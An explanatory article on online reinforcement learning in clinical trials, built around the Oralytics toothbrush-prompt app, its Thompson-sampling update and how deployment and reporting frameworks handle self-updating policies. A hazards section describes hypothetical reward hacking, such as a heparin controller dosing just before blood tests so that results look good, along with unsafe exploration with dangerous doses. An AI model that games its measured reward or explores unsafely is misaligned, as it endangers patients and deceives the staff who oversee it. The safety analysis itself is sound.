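# Why online reinforcement learning raises deployment problems that offline machine-learning frameworks do not address

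## What is online reinforcement learning, and how does a deployed system run?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. It acts, measures what follows and adjusts its later choices. In many well-known uses, this learning ends before release. Engineers train the program in a simulator or on old records, test it and then release it. In online reinforcement learning, the program keeps learning from the people it serves after release, so it can treat them differently in the tenth week than in the first.

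Websites use online reinforcement learning (RL) to choose advertisements and recommendations, and health researchers use it to time phone messages about exercise, medication or smoking. It fits poorly with existing guidance on deploying machine learning, most of which assumes that a model does not change between checks. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) argued that inherent properties of online RL raise problems this guidance does not address. How well that argument holds depends on what such a system does from day to day, and the same research group has described one in unusual detail.

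That system is Oralytics, a phone app and sensor-equipped electric toothbrush for adults at risk of dental disease. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. Twice a day, or 140 times per participant, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt encouraging good brushing. The basic terms of RL apply to the trial as follows.

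| Term | Meaning | In Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| State | The information about the person and the situation that goes into a choice | Time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the participant opened the app the day before |
| Action | One of the options open to the system | Send a prompt, or send nothing |
| Reward | The number the system tries to make as large as possible | Seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty for over-prompting |
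| Policy | The rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action | A probability of sending a prompt |
| Decision point | A moment at which the system chooses an action | One hour before the participant's usual morning and evening brushing times |
| Update time | A moment at which the system revises its policy from new data | Sunday at 4:04 a.m., Pacific time |

Everything the algorithm learns depends on how its reward is defined. In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with the seconds a participant spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180 so that the algorithm would gain nothing from over-brushing. They then subtracted a penalty whenever the algorithm sent a prompt to someone who had recently received many. The penalty applied once prompts had been sent on roughly 80% of recent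 occasions for most participants, or about half for those who already brushed well. The team expected people to tire of prompts, and the penalty stands in for that delayed effect.

### Three ways of updating

Reinforcement learning can produce a fixed model, which learns from past data and does not change while in use. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that beat champion human drivers in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it with a fixed policy. According to the paper, this worked partly because the simulator allowed practice on a huge scale without real crashes, and partly because the essentials of the game stayed the same from race to race.

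Many products instead use a model that a team retrains in batches. The team collects data from the deployed version, trains a successor, tests it and releases it. Between releases the model stays fixed, like the racing program.

An online reinforcement learning system automatically updates its policy during deployment, using data that its own actions helped produce. How often a system updates does not determine whether it is online. A company can retrain a model every night and still be releasing fixed models, if each version must pass checks before release. Oralytics updated only once a week, but it used each new policy on participants immediately. MiWaves, a sister trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, updated daily.

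The same project can use both online learning and retraining between releases. The Oralytics team ran an early version of the algorithm in a small pilot, revised it for the main trial, and then began revising it again for a second phase. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance, and if staff alter an algorithm partway through a trial, other scientists can no longer tell exactly what treatment people received. Trella and colleagues therefore wanted the algorithm to run during the main trial with as little ad hoc intervention as possible, updating its policy while the code stayed the same.

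Why let the policy move at all? Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, recommend online learning where society or the population has changed since the last deployment, or where individuals respond very differently, so that the old rules may no longer suit the people now using the system. Three terms are useful here:

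- **Heterogeneity** means differences between people in how they respond to the same action. A seven o'clock alarm gets one person out of bed and merely annoys another.
- **Non-stationarity** is change over time in how people or the environment respond to the same action in the same situation, as when somebody who used to rise at the first ring starts sleeping through it.
- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it now meets. A bakery that plans its baking from summer sales will misjudge December.

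Non-stationarity usually produces distribution shift eventually, but so does enrolling different kinds of people, even if nobody's habits change.

### One prompt, from toothbrush to phone

When a participant brushes, sensors in the toothbrush record how long the session lasts and how hard the participant presses. Once the brush is back in its dock, the data go to an outside company's commercial cloud. A program called the main controller collects the data from there, along with records of the participant's app use. The controller also keeps the list of who is in the trial and passes data between the outside company, the phones and the RL service, which is the software that contains the learning algorithm.

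At around four on Wednesday morning, a scheduled job starts the RL service, which requests the current list of participants and their latest data. The service matches Tuesday's brushing with the state and action that preceded it, and stores the three together as one data point. It then works out each participant's current state, calculates a probability of sending a prompt, and makes a random draw with that probability to decide whether to send one. It does this for both of Wednesday's decision points, morning and evening, in the same run. The service usually runs without data on Tuesday evening's brushing, because the period for measuring it lasts until Wednesday's first decision point.

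If the random draw selects a prompt, the controller picks its content at random from three categories. One offers a gift for the participant, and another offers a gift for a favourite charity. The third is a question and answer in the morning or, in the evening, feedback on earlier brushing. The phone fetches the new schedule only when the participant opens the Oralytics app. The app then places the prompts in the phone's notification system, to appear an hour before the usual brushing time.

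Trella and colleagues could not expect participants to open the app every day to update their schedule, so they had the service create a full 70-day schedule each morning. The service chooses the first day's actions using the participant's current state. For the rest of the first two weeks, it fills in unknown state values by carrying forward the latest brushing average and assuming that the participant has not opened the app. Beyond two weeks, it schedules prompts with probability 0.5, whatever the state. The full schedule also keeps prompts coming if a server fails.

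As a result, the prompts on a person's phone may not come from the newest policy on the server. Someone who last opened the app ten days ago still receives prompts that an earlier policy chose. This makes it harder to determine which version of the system a person is using than it would be with a fixed model.

### How the algorithm chooses

The Oralytics algorithm is a modified contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several levers with unknown payouts must divide plays between the lever that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. "Contextual" means that the best action may depend on the state. A bandit is a single-step form of reinforcement learning: it compares the expected immediate reward of each action and ignores any effect the action may have on later states.

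That assumption is false for phone prompts, because a prompt today can make tomorrow's less welcome. The designers knew this but chose a bandit because brushing data are so noisy. In their pilot data, the variation that their model could not explain had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. With only 140 decision points per person, an algorithm that also estimated delayed effects would have been learning largely from noise. The penalty in the reward roughly accounts for the delayed effects that the bandit ignores.

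The algorithm chooses between actions using Thompson sampling, a method proposed in 1933 for allocating treatments in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it with an example of three actions. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. A greedy rule, which always takes the action with the best record, would keep picking the first almost indefinitely, even though the third has had so few trials that it could easily be the best.

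Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the success rate of each action, which narrows as data on that action accumulate. At each turn it draws one rate at random from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. In the example it selects the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second practically never. These percentages are also the probabilities, given the data so far, that each action is the best one, so the method concentrates its experiments on actions that could still prove to be the best.

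With only two actions the calculation is simpler still. What matters is the benefit of a prompt, meaning the expected reward from sending one minus the expected reward from not sending one, in the participant's current state. Oralytics estimates this with a linear model, a weighted sum of the features that make up the state, and holds a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. For any given state that yields an estimated benefit with a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*. Under ordinary Thompson sampling the probability of sending a prompt is the probability that the benefit is above zero:

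P(send) = Φ(*m* / *s*)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which gives the share of the curve lying below a given value.

### The Sunday update

The Oralytics team built the starting distribution over the weights, known as the prior, from the pilot's nine participants and the project scientists' judgement. Under this prior, a prompt was expected to add about 53 seconds of brushing for somebody who had opened the app the day before and nothing for everyone else, with wide uncertainty around both estimates. The system made all its choices from this prior until the first Sunday after the fifteenth participant had started. Updates ran in the background meanwhile, but the system did not act on them.

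From then on, each Sunday's update changed what participants received. The update recalculated the distribution from the prior and all data stored so far, including data from participants who had finished the trial. Older data counted as much as newer data. All participants shared a single model, an arrangement called full pooling, because each person contributed only 14 data points a week.

In the simplest case, with one unknown benefit, the arithmetic fits on a line:

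1 / *s*²(new) = 1 / *s*²(old) + *n* / σ²

Here *n* is the number of relevant observations, and σ² is the variance of the noise. More data make *s* smaller, but it shrinks more slowly when the data are noisier. The new mean is an average of the old mean and the estimate from the new data, each weighted by its precision. Oralytics does the same calculation with matrices, for 15 weights at once.

As an example of the two formulas together, suppose that the estimated benefit of a prompt for a participant in a certain state has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The probability of sending is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Over the following weeks, new data agree with the estimate, so the mean stays at 0.5 while the standard deviation falls to 0.5. The probability is now Φ(1), or 0.84. If the participant were in that state at all 14 decision points of a week, the expected number of prompts would rise from just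 under ten to just under twelve. If the data had instead moved the mean to −0.5, with the same fall in standard deviation, the probability would have dropped to 0.16.

The same person in the same state now gets different treatment, though nobody has changed the code. The participant may not have done anything to cause this, since under full pooling the data that narrowed the estimate may have come entirely from other people. A fixed model, given the same state, would have kept the probability at 0.69 until the end of the trial.

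Oralytics used a smoothed version of this rule. Ordinary Thompson sampling treats each draw as a yes or a no, with a sharp break at zero, and where the true benefit is small, chance differences in the data can carry the probability a long way in either direction. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, show that standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling among them, can behave so differently from one run of a trial to the next that common statistical analyses fail to agree, however many people take part. Oralytics replaces the sharp break with an S-shaped curve. A draw *x* for the benefit gives a probability

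ρ(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + *c* e^(−*bx*))

and the system averages ρ over all the draws it might have made. The constant *b* sets how steeply the curve climbs, and *c* shifts it to the right, so that a prompt with no apparent benefit goes out less than half the time. Since the curve never rises above 0.8, the 0.84 of the example could not occur in Oralytics, but the probability still moves whenever a Sunday update shifts the estimate or narrows it.

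## What do existing deployment frameworks ask for, and where do they assume a fixed model?

A deployment framework is a set of criteria, checks or reporting rules for putting machine learning into real use. Medicine has dozens. Some are checklists for reporting a trial, some describe how an outside body should audit a product, and others list hazards to consider before release. Trella and colleagues accepted that this literature is well established and that part of it is specific to health.

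In the introduction to their paper, they claimed without exception that this literature nevertheless misses problems inherent to online RL, and cited four works, on auditing, clinical safety, the qualities of an ideal medical algorithm and data handling. Later they wrote only that "many" frameworks concern models trained on past data and fixed before deployment, and they presented their own proposals as extensions of existing practice. A single framework that dealt properly with a self-updating policy would refute the first claim, but the second could still be true even if several did.

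Trella and colleagues reasoned that staff can compare a prediction with what later happened, but can't tell from such a comparison whether an action was the best choice. With an offline model, people can adjust settings, check that learning has settled and run clinical evaluations before release. Trella and colleagues held that a team can validate an online algorithm only after the trial ends. Earlier work covered updates between trials, with a policy that stayed fixed during each trial. When the policy changes during a trial, staff have to catch problems as they arise.

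### Passing a test before release

One standard on their list is a minimum level of prediction accuracy, for which they cite Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*. Such a standard suits a model that reads scans, but it is a poor guide to whether an algorithm like Oralytics chooses actions well.

Suppose a prompt adds ten seconds of brushing, the algorithm sends one on half of all occasions, and the unexplained variation in brushing time is about 62 seconds, as in the pilot. A model that captured the effect of prompts exactly would have a typical error of 62 seconds. A model that ignored prompts would have an additional error of five seconds, too high or too low, on each occasion, which raises the typical error to √(62² + 5²), or about 62.2 seconds. Both models would meet or both would miss almost any accuracy threshold, though only the first would help decide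 when to send a prompt.

Oala and colleagues, however, set no accuracy threshold and advised evaluators to look beyond accuracy. Their audit scheme draws largely on a joint effort by the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization. Its technical part covers robustness, bias, uncertainty and data quality as well as predictive performance. Its clinical part examines whether the tool is useful where clinicians will use it, and its regulatory part compares the tool with laws and technical standards. The scheme does not exclude algorithms that choose actions.

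The difficulty is auditing tools often enough. Under the scheme, experts from an independent body, perhaps one appointed by a government, would examine a tool at one or more stages of its life and write a standard report, drawing partly on a questionnaire filled in by the tool's users. Oala and colleagues noted that professional auditors have limited time and budgets. They also expected that new rules allowing developers to plan changes in advance would speed up software updates and might require more frequent audits, so they were developing software to automate some of the work.

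Oralytics updated its policy on Sundays at four in the morning, and no panel could have met between an update and the new policy's first use. Much of the evidence the panel needed would also have been missing, because nobody had yet received prompts from the new policy. MiWaves updated daily, so a panel would have had to meet every night.

A computer could still run some checks in that time. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes safety tests for the AI Clinician, an RL system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers defined certain decisions as obviously dangerous, tested the system in four scenarios and then changed its reward to discourage those decisions. The modified system was 12% less likely than human clinicians to suggest them. Because people write the scenarios in advance, software could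 repeat such tests after every update, although they would catch only the dangers that somebody had thought of.

### Naming the version

Trella and colleagues also drew on CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out its 14 items, which researchers report in addition to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Under one item, researchers state which version of the algorithm they used. Trella and colleagues argued that, for an online algorithm, a team needs to save every policy update, the data behind it and any change to the code.

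The explanation accompanying the one-line item adds that researchers should report whether the version changed during the trial, what changed and why. Read broadly, this covers Sunday updates, and software can save each policy automatically. But if "version" means the code, a team could truthfully report a single version throughout, however often the policy changed.

The guideline's developers discussed "continuously evolving" AI at length in their consensus meeting but left it out, on the grounds that the field was young and had no tangible examples in health care. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the guideline did not yet address "adaptive" algorithms, but thought this was unlikely to be a problem at the time.

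The CONSORT-AI team's reason for the exclusion is questionable, because examples of learning systems in health care were rare but did exist. Trella and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Yom-Tov and colleagues about an RL system that encouraged people with diabetes to be physically active. In May 2019, the CONSORT-AI team searched a US registry for existing trials using the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning", but not "reinforcement learning". They found 316 registered trials, only seven of which had published results.

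Liu and colleagues also warned that incremental software changes, including continuous ones, could have serious consequences for safety after deployment. They advised developers to document such changes by version and plan for surveillance. That advice applies well to online RL, but it appears in the discussion, not in the 14 items.

### Changing data and "dynamic" algorithms

Trella and colleagues cite Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) for the requirement that training data should allow a model to represent its task accurately. Sambasivan and colleagues wrote about "data cascades", in which early faults in data cause problems later. A team with a fixed model can check its training data before release, but with online RL most of the training data do not exist at that point.

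A bad sensor reading may lead a fixed model to make one poor decision, but an online algorithm may also learn from the reading. Under full pooling, the error can then affect what other participants receive. Checks on training data therefore have to continue for as long as the algorithm learns.

Guidance on health AI has long dealt with distribution shift. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) put it first among their short-term safety issues. One of their examples is a model for predicting acute kidney injury that produced more false alarms as the condition became less common. They suggested that safety staff ask how the makers of any product will monitor and maintain it to adjust for such drift.

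An online RL system can partly adapt to drift because its updates use new data, but those updates also make drift harder to diagnose. With a fixed model, staff can compare this month's errors with those at release and look for what has changed in the patients or the equipment. If an online system starts doing worse, the cause could be a change in the patients or a bad update. Staff can tell these apart only if they know which policy was in use at each decision point.

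*Ideal algorithms in healthcare* (Loftus, Tighe and colleagues, 2022) lists six criteria for an ideal algorithm: explainable, dynamic, precise, autonomous, fair and reproducible. It calls an algorithm dynamic if it makes new predictions as new data about a patient arrive. Its example is DeepSOFA, which keeps revising an intensive care patient's estimated risk of death as new measurements come in. The rule that turns those measurements into a prediction stays the same, so the criterion does not cover online learning, in which the rule itself changes.

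Loftus and colleagues recommend measuring a dynamic algorithm's performance at several set times, including the point at which performance should level off. An online policy's performance may never level off if people's responses keep changing. Under fairness, they also recommend re-evaluating models over time, because populations and medical practice change. This advice addresses drift and assumes that a model stays the same until somebody revises it. When three raters applied the paper's checklist to eight highly cited medical algorithms, they marked "dynamic" as not applicable for every one.

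### Hazards that earlier authors described

The best evidence against the strong version of the claim comes from the long-term issues that Challen and colleagues described. They took these from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which Trella and colleagues also cite. To show what the hazards might look like in medicine, they imagined a system that keeps learning while it controls a patient's infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots:

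- **Reward hacking:** The system gives a pulse of the drug just before each blood test. The results look good, although control between tests is poor.
- **Unsafe exploration:** The system tries dangerously large doses to see whether they bring clotting under control faster.
- **Negative side effects:** The system keeps clotting within the target range, but the infusions this requires delay the patient's other medicines.
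- **Unscalable oversight:** The system's new strategies require blood tests too often for staff to provide them conveniently or cheaply.

They also described how frequent updates could make a prediction fulfil itself. Suppose a model predicts poor outcomes for certain cancer patients, so doctors offer them palliative care instead of trying to cure them. Those patients then have poor outcomes, and updating the model on these results strengthens its original prediction.

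Challen and colleagues described these online-learning problems five years before Trella and colleagues published. The strong claim that offline frameworks do not address them is therefore false if "address" means "mention", but it holds up better if "address" means telling people what to do. Challen and colleagues' list of quality-control questions covers only short- and medium-term issues, so a safety officer using it to assess Oralytics would have found no question about exploration or reward hacking. Challen and colleagues called the long-term issues "merely theoretical" in medicine and referred readers to Amodei and colleagues for remedies.

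One reason may be the kind of system they had in mind. They thought autonomous systems were a long way from practical use in medicine, and their examples were insulin pumps and ventilators. The Oralytics trial began four years later. Its system also acted without a clinician's approval, but the worst it could do directly was send someone too many or too few messages about toothbrushing.

Later guides have repeated the warnings without adding cases from real deployments. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* refers readers to Challen and colleagues for a fuller list of risks and illustrates the pitfalls of RL with fictitious examples. Outside health, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* lists reward hacking and unsafe exploration as problems specific to RL. Its example, also hypothetical, is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people and might learn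 to report people constantly.

### Which requirements can a weekly update meet?

The table takes six common requirements and considers each for a system like Oralytics.

| Requirement | Source | Can a policy that updates weekly meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | Trella and colleagues, citing Oala and colleagues | Yes, but passing reveals little about how well the policy chooses actions |
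| Named version | Liu and colleagues | Yes, if each update counts as a version and the software saves it |
| Drift check | Challen and colleagues, Loftus and colleagues | Yes, if staff know which policy was in force at each decision point |
| Explanation | Loftus and colleagues | Yes for a simple model, but each explanation needs a date |
| Human sign-off | The audit scheme of Oala and colleagues | Not for each policy, but people can approve the code, the update rule and the limits |
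| Reproducibility | Loftus and colleagues | In part: others can rerun the algorithm on saved data, but a repeat of the trial would produce different policies |

Loftus and colleagues want clinicians to be able to work through a model's calculation in their heads. Oralytics makes this fairly easy, because the estimated benefit of a prompt depends on just five weights: a constant and one for each of the four features of the state. Anybody could read them off on a given day. The weights may have changed by the following Monday, though, so a participant who asks about a prompt from ten days ago needs an explanation based on the weights that produced it.

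Human sign-off is the hardest requirement to meet, but people can keep control without approving every policy separately. In Oralytics, people could approve the limits on the probability of sending a prompt, 0.2 and 0.8, once before the trial, and those limits then applied to every later policy, including ones nobody had seen. In general, a self-updating system can satisfy rules about how it updates, what it must never do and what it records, but not a rule that somebody must measure each policy's results in use before any patient encounters it.

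### Why a series of model cards is not enough

Outside health, developers often document a model with a model card, a short description of its intended uses and performance. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why publishing a new card whenever the model changes would not be enough.

A system's effects on people develop across updates, but a card describes only one version. In predictive policing, for example, if police send more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, they will record more arrests there, and a model updated on those records will recommend still more patrols there. Each version might predict arrests accurately, so every card could look satisfactory.

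Second, a model card leaves out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected it to do and what evidence would change their minds. Without this, an outsider cannot tell whether an update has undermined an assumption behind the system. Finally, people often use a model through an interface that looks the same from month to month while the model behind it changes, so they may not realise that the card they read is out of date.

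Gilbert and colleagues proposed a different document, the Reward Report, which developers revise for as long as the system is in use. It has six sections:

1. **System details** state who runs the system and over what period the reward applies.
2. **Optimisation intent** covers what the system should achieve and why a fixed rule would not do. Designers list the measures that make up the reward, those they watch separately and any known cases of reward hacking.
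3. **Institutional interface** identifies the people whom the system affects and explains how they can contest its decisions.
4. **Implementation** describes the reward, the algorithm and the flow of data, including how often the system retrains.
5. **Evaluation** gives the results of tests before release and any unexpected behaviour afterwards.
6. **System maintenance** sets a timetable for revising the report and lists events that call for an earlier revision, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. It also contains a changelog with the reasons for each update.

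According to Gilbert and colleagues, the changelog is the main difference from other documentation because each entry reviews the assumptions in earlier editions. For Oralytics, the first edition would record why the reward includes a penalty for over-prompting. If the trial data showed that people did not tire of prompts, the next edition would have to explain whether the penalty should stay, which a model card for one Sunday's policy would not require.

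The main example of a Reward Report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve with user feedback. Meta had already published model cards for the underlying language model. The Reward Report added questions about the whole system, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

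The Reward Reports framework came out two years before the paper by Trella and colleagues, who do not cite it. It is an exception to the claim that existing guidance assumes a fixed model, but it does not cover everything an online trial needs. People write and revise the reports, so a report cannot stop a faulty update when no one is working. The template also does not ask for the action-selection probability at each decision point, which Trella and colleagues consider essential.

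The evidence for Reward Reports is also limited. Gilbert and colleagues present worked examples, including a film recommender and a traffic-control project, but do not test whether a report led anyone to notice or prevent harm. Another of their examples, BlenderBot 3, collected feedback for later model updates, so it is closer to batch retraining than to a policy that changes by itself. According to the project's website, many questions remain about how the framework applies to different uses of RL.

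### Do newer health frameworks narrow the gap?

Many more health frameworks have appeared since those that Trella and colleagues cited. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI. Of these, 88% were for research, not for deciding whether a tool was fit for clinical use. They also scored the frameworks against ten UNESCO ethical principles. Human oversight scored lowest, at 24.4%, followed by adaptive governance, at 33.3%.

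Adaptive governance is about how institutions oversee AI as it develops, so the figure does not show how many frameworks cover self-updating algorithms. The performance measures that the reviewers looked for are more informative, and included sensitivity (the share of real cases that a model detects), specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) and calibration (whether events with a predicted risk of 20% happen about 20% of the time). These measures all evaluate predictions. They would not show whether sending someone a prompt to brush their teeth was a good choice, because the prompt is not a diagnosis that can be correct or incorrect.

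Some recent frameworks pay more attention to what happens after release. FUTURE-AI is an international guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, with six principles and thirty recommended practices. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, these practices include continuous quality control of inputs and outputs, periodic audits for drift, and logs of the AI's predictions and of clinical decisions. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* places continuous auditing under the guideline's principle of traceability, which requires documentation throughout a system's life. *AI for IMPACTS Framework* describes another framework that includes monitoring for drift throughout the life cycle.

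Online RL needs all of this, so these frameworks already cover part of the monitoring it requires. A log of every decision would be especially useful for working out which policy a participant was receiving. Drift audits are less well suited because they are designed to detect a model that performs worse as the world changes. In an online system, an update can also introduce a fault, for instance if the software reads the wrong data. If the system updates weekly, about 26 updates would take place between six-monthly audits.

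Reporting guidelines have changed more slowly. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, lists CONSORT-AI among current guidance, along with DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early-stage evaluation that covers how to document model updates. Researchers who test online RL sometimes use other checklists. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a 60-day trial with four groups, one of which received exercise messages that an adaptive RL algorithm selected and timed. The paper follows CONSORT-EHEALTH, a checklist for trials of online and mobile health applications.

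CONSORT-AI builds on the standard checklist for randomised trials, which has since changed. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* describes plans to work with the developers of the checklist's many extensions to bring them into line with the new text, and recommends using the existing versions until then. For AI, the existing version is the 2020 guideline, which leaves out continuously evolving systems.

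## How can an algorithm be tested before release if it will change afterwards?

Reporting guidelines apply to a trial that is under way or finished. Before the trial starts, the team must decide whether the algorithm is good enough to use on people. But with an online algorithm, most of the policies that will be used on those people do not exist yet.

Developers can test a fixed model by running it on records kept out of the training data and counting the errors, because people will later use that same model. An online algorithm is a learning rule that turns the states, actions and rewards recorded so far into a policy. Different participants would lead to different policies, so the team has to test the rule on many possible groups of people.

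Held-out records also show only the outcome of the action taken, not what would have happened under another. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) calls evaluation in this setting "frustratingly difficult" compared with ordinary machine learning.

### Replaying old records

One solution is to let the algorithm learn from a log of past events. Li, Chu and colleagues did this with visits to Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). Their method, called replay, needs a log from a period when the site picked stories at random. For each visit, the algorithm picks a story. If the site showed the visitor that story, the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked on it. Otherwise, the tester discards the visit. The algorithm keeps learning during the test, much as it would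 in use, and the tester doesn't need a model of the visitors. Replay results agreed well with live tests on the site. *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach from bandits to reinforcement learning in general.

With ten stories to choose from, replay discards about nine visits in ten. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) explains why this matters when conditions change. A news story stays up for between a few hours and two days, and it attracts fewer clicks as it ages. An algorithm that sees a tenth of the visits has far fewer visits from which to learn about each story before it disappears. A longer log would not help, because it would contain different stories.

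The Oralytics team could not use replay because its early data came from a study that sent no messages. Whenever an algorithm chose to send a message, the log would have had no matching event. The team had to simulate people instead.

### The one-way door

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call the design of a trial algorithm a "one-way door", a phrase they credit to Jeff Bezos, because the team cannot revise it once a preregistered trial begins. The team may have to keep a poor learning rule until the last participant finishes, whereas an online shop can replace a poor recommendation algorithm the next day.

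The team can still correct some mistakes. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MiWaves developers found a bug during their pilot that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They released a corrected version, with a new version number, while the pilot was still running. The fix made the code match the existing design, whereas changing the design because early results looked disappointing would break the preregistered protocol.

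The algorithm therefore has to run from one update to the next without manual tuning. This favours simple models with closed-form updates, in which a formula gives the new estimates exactly, in a predictable number of steps. The Sunday update in Oralytics works this way. Many richer models have no such formula, so the software has to approximate the answer repeatedly, and it may stop too soon or never converge. The MiWaves team also chose a model with closed-form updates to avoid this. However, simple models describe behaviour more crudely. A linear model can predict a negative brushing time, for example.

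### Three criteria for a learning rule

Trella and colleagues adapted a data-science framework called PCS (predictability, computability and stability) to compare possible designs. Teams use the original framework to check whether a model predicts new data well, whether it runs efficiently, and whether the results hold after small changes to the data or the analysis.

Good predictions do not guarantee good choices of action, so Trella and colleagues replaced predictability with personalisation, meaning how much reward the algorithm earns for each person. They averaged each person's reward over the trial, then calculated the mean across everybody and the 25th percentile, which a quarter of people fall below. An algorithm that helped most people at the expense of those who brushed least could have a high mean but a low 25th percentile. They also tracked the average during the trial to see how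 quickly each algorithm learned.

The team expanded computability to include anything that might stop the algorithm from working on time. For instance, they wanted to use a participant's morning brushing to decide whether to send the evening prompt, but that data would arrive only if the participant opened the app in between. They also had to account for the engineering budget. Because they needed useful data afterwards, they kept every candidate algorithm's probability of sending a message between 0.35 and 0.75.

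To be considered stable, the algorithm now had to perform well in a range of plausible environments as well as run without constant attention, because the team did not know which environment it would run in.

### Simulating the Oralytics trial

The team started with ROBAS 2, a study that had recorded the brushing of 32 people for 28 days. Their first simulator used one statistical model for everybody, and the simulated people were too much alike. The team then fitted a separate model to each person, choosing whichever of three model types had the smallest error. Each model first determined whether the person brushed and then for how long.

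Trella and colleagues report in an appendix that the simulated people skipped about 40% of sessions, compared with 38% in the real data. When they did brush, they averaged between 131 and 135 seconds, compared with 138 in the real data.

Nobody in ROBAS 2 had received a message, so the team had to make up the effects of messages, with advice from experts in oral and behavioural health. They assumed that a message would affect brushing about as much as ordinary influences, such as the time of day, and took the average size of those influences from the fitted models. In half of the environments, everyone with the same type of model responded equally to messages. In the other half, each person's response was drawn from a bell curve around that average. The team also varied whether behaviour drifted during the study, making four environments in all.

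All six candidate algorithms used Thompson sampling. Three used a linear model of the reward, and three used a zero-inflated Poisson model, which represents whether someone brushes separately from how long they brush and has no closed-form update. For each model, one version learned from each person separately, one pooled data within groups of four, and one pooled everyone's data. The team withheld from the algorithms some of the information that drove the simulated behaviour, such as how often a person had brushed recently, to test how well they performed with incomplete information.

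Each simulated trial drew 72 people from the 32 models, with repeats. Four people joined each week, each person had 140 decision points, and the algorithm updated weekly. The team ran 100 trials for every pairing of candidate and environment, for about 24 million decisions in total. The table gives the mean brushing time in seconds, with the 25th percentile in brackets.

| Candidate | Varied effects, no drift | Varied effects, drift | Shared effects, no drift | Shared effects, drift |
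|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, everyone pooled | 101.3 (69.8) | 104.0 (75.4) | 109.0 (77.3) | 111.2 (81.7) |
| Linear, groups of four | 99.8 (68.0) | 102.3 (73.3) | 107.6 (75.8) | 109.5 (79.8) |
| Linear, each person alone | 97.2 (65.6) | 99.7 (70.7) | 103.7 (70.9) | 105.6 (74.8) |
| Poisson, everyone pooled | 100.8 (69.4) | 103.4 (74.6) | 108.4 (76.3) | 110.5 (80.4) |
| Poisson, groups of four | 100.5 (68.9) | 103.0 (73.8) | 108.2 (75.9) | 110.2 (80.4) |
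| Poisson, each person alone | 100.0 (67.9) | 102.6 (73.8) | 107.2 (74.9) | 109.4 (78.7) |

The linear model that pooled everyone's data performed best in all four environments on both measures. The team had expected the Poisson model to perform best, because it suits data with so many skipped sessions. They think it did worse because it had more parameters to estimate from the same small amount of data.

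The pooled linear model averaged only 0.5 to 0.7 seconds more than the pooled Poisson model, roughly the standard error of each average, so its closed-form update is a stronger reason to prefer it than the simulation result. The benefit of pooling is clearer, at least for the linear model, where it added four to six seconds compared with learning from each person's data separately.

### Assumptions about untried actions

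A racing simulator can rely on the physics of cars, but Trella and colleagues had no comparable theory of how people respond to messages, so they based the simulated responses on their own judgement. The close match with ROBAS 2 does not show that these responses are realistic, because it concerns only how people brush when they get no messages.

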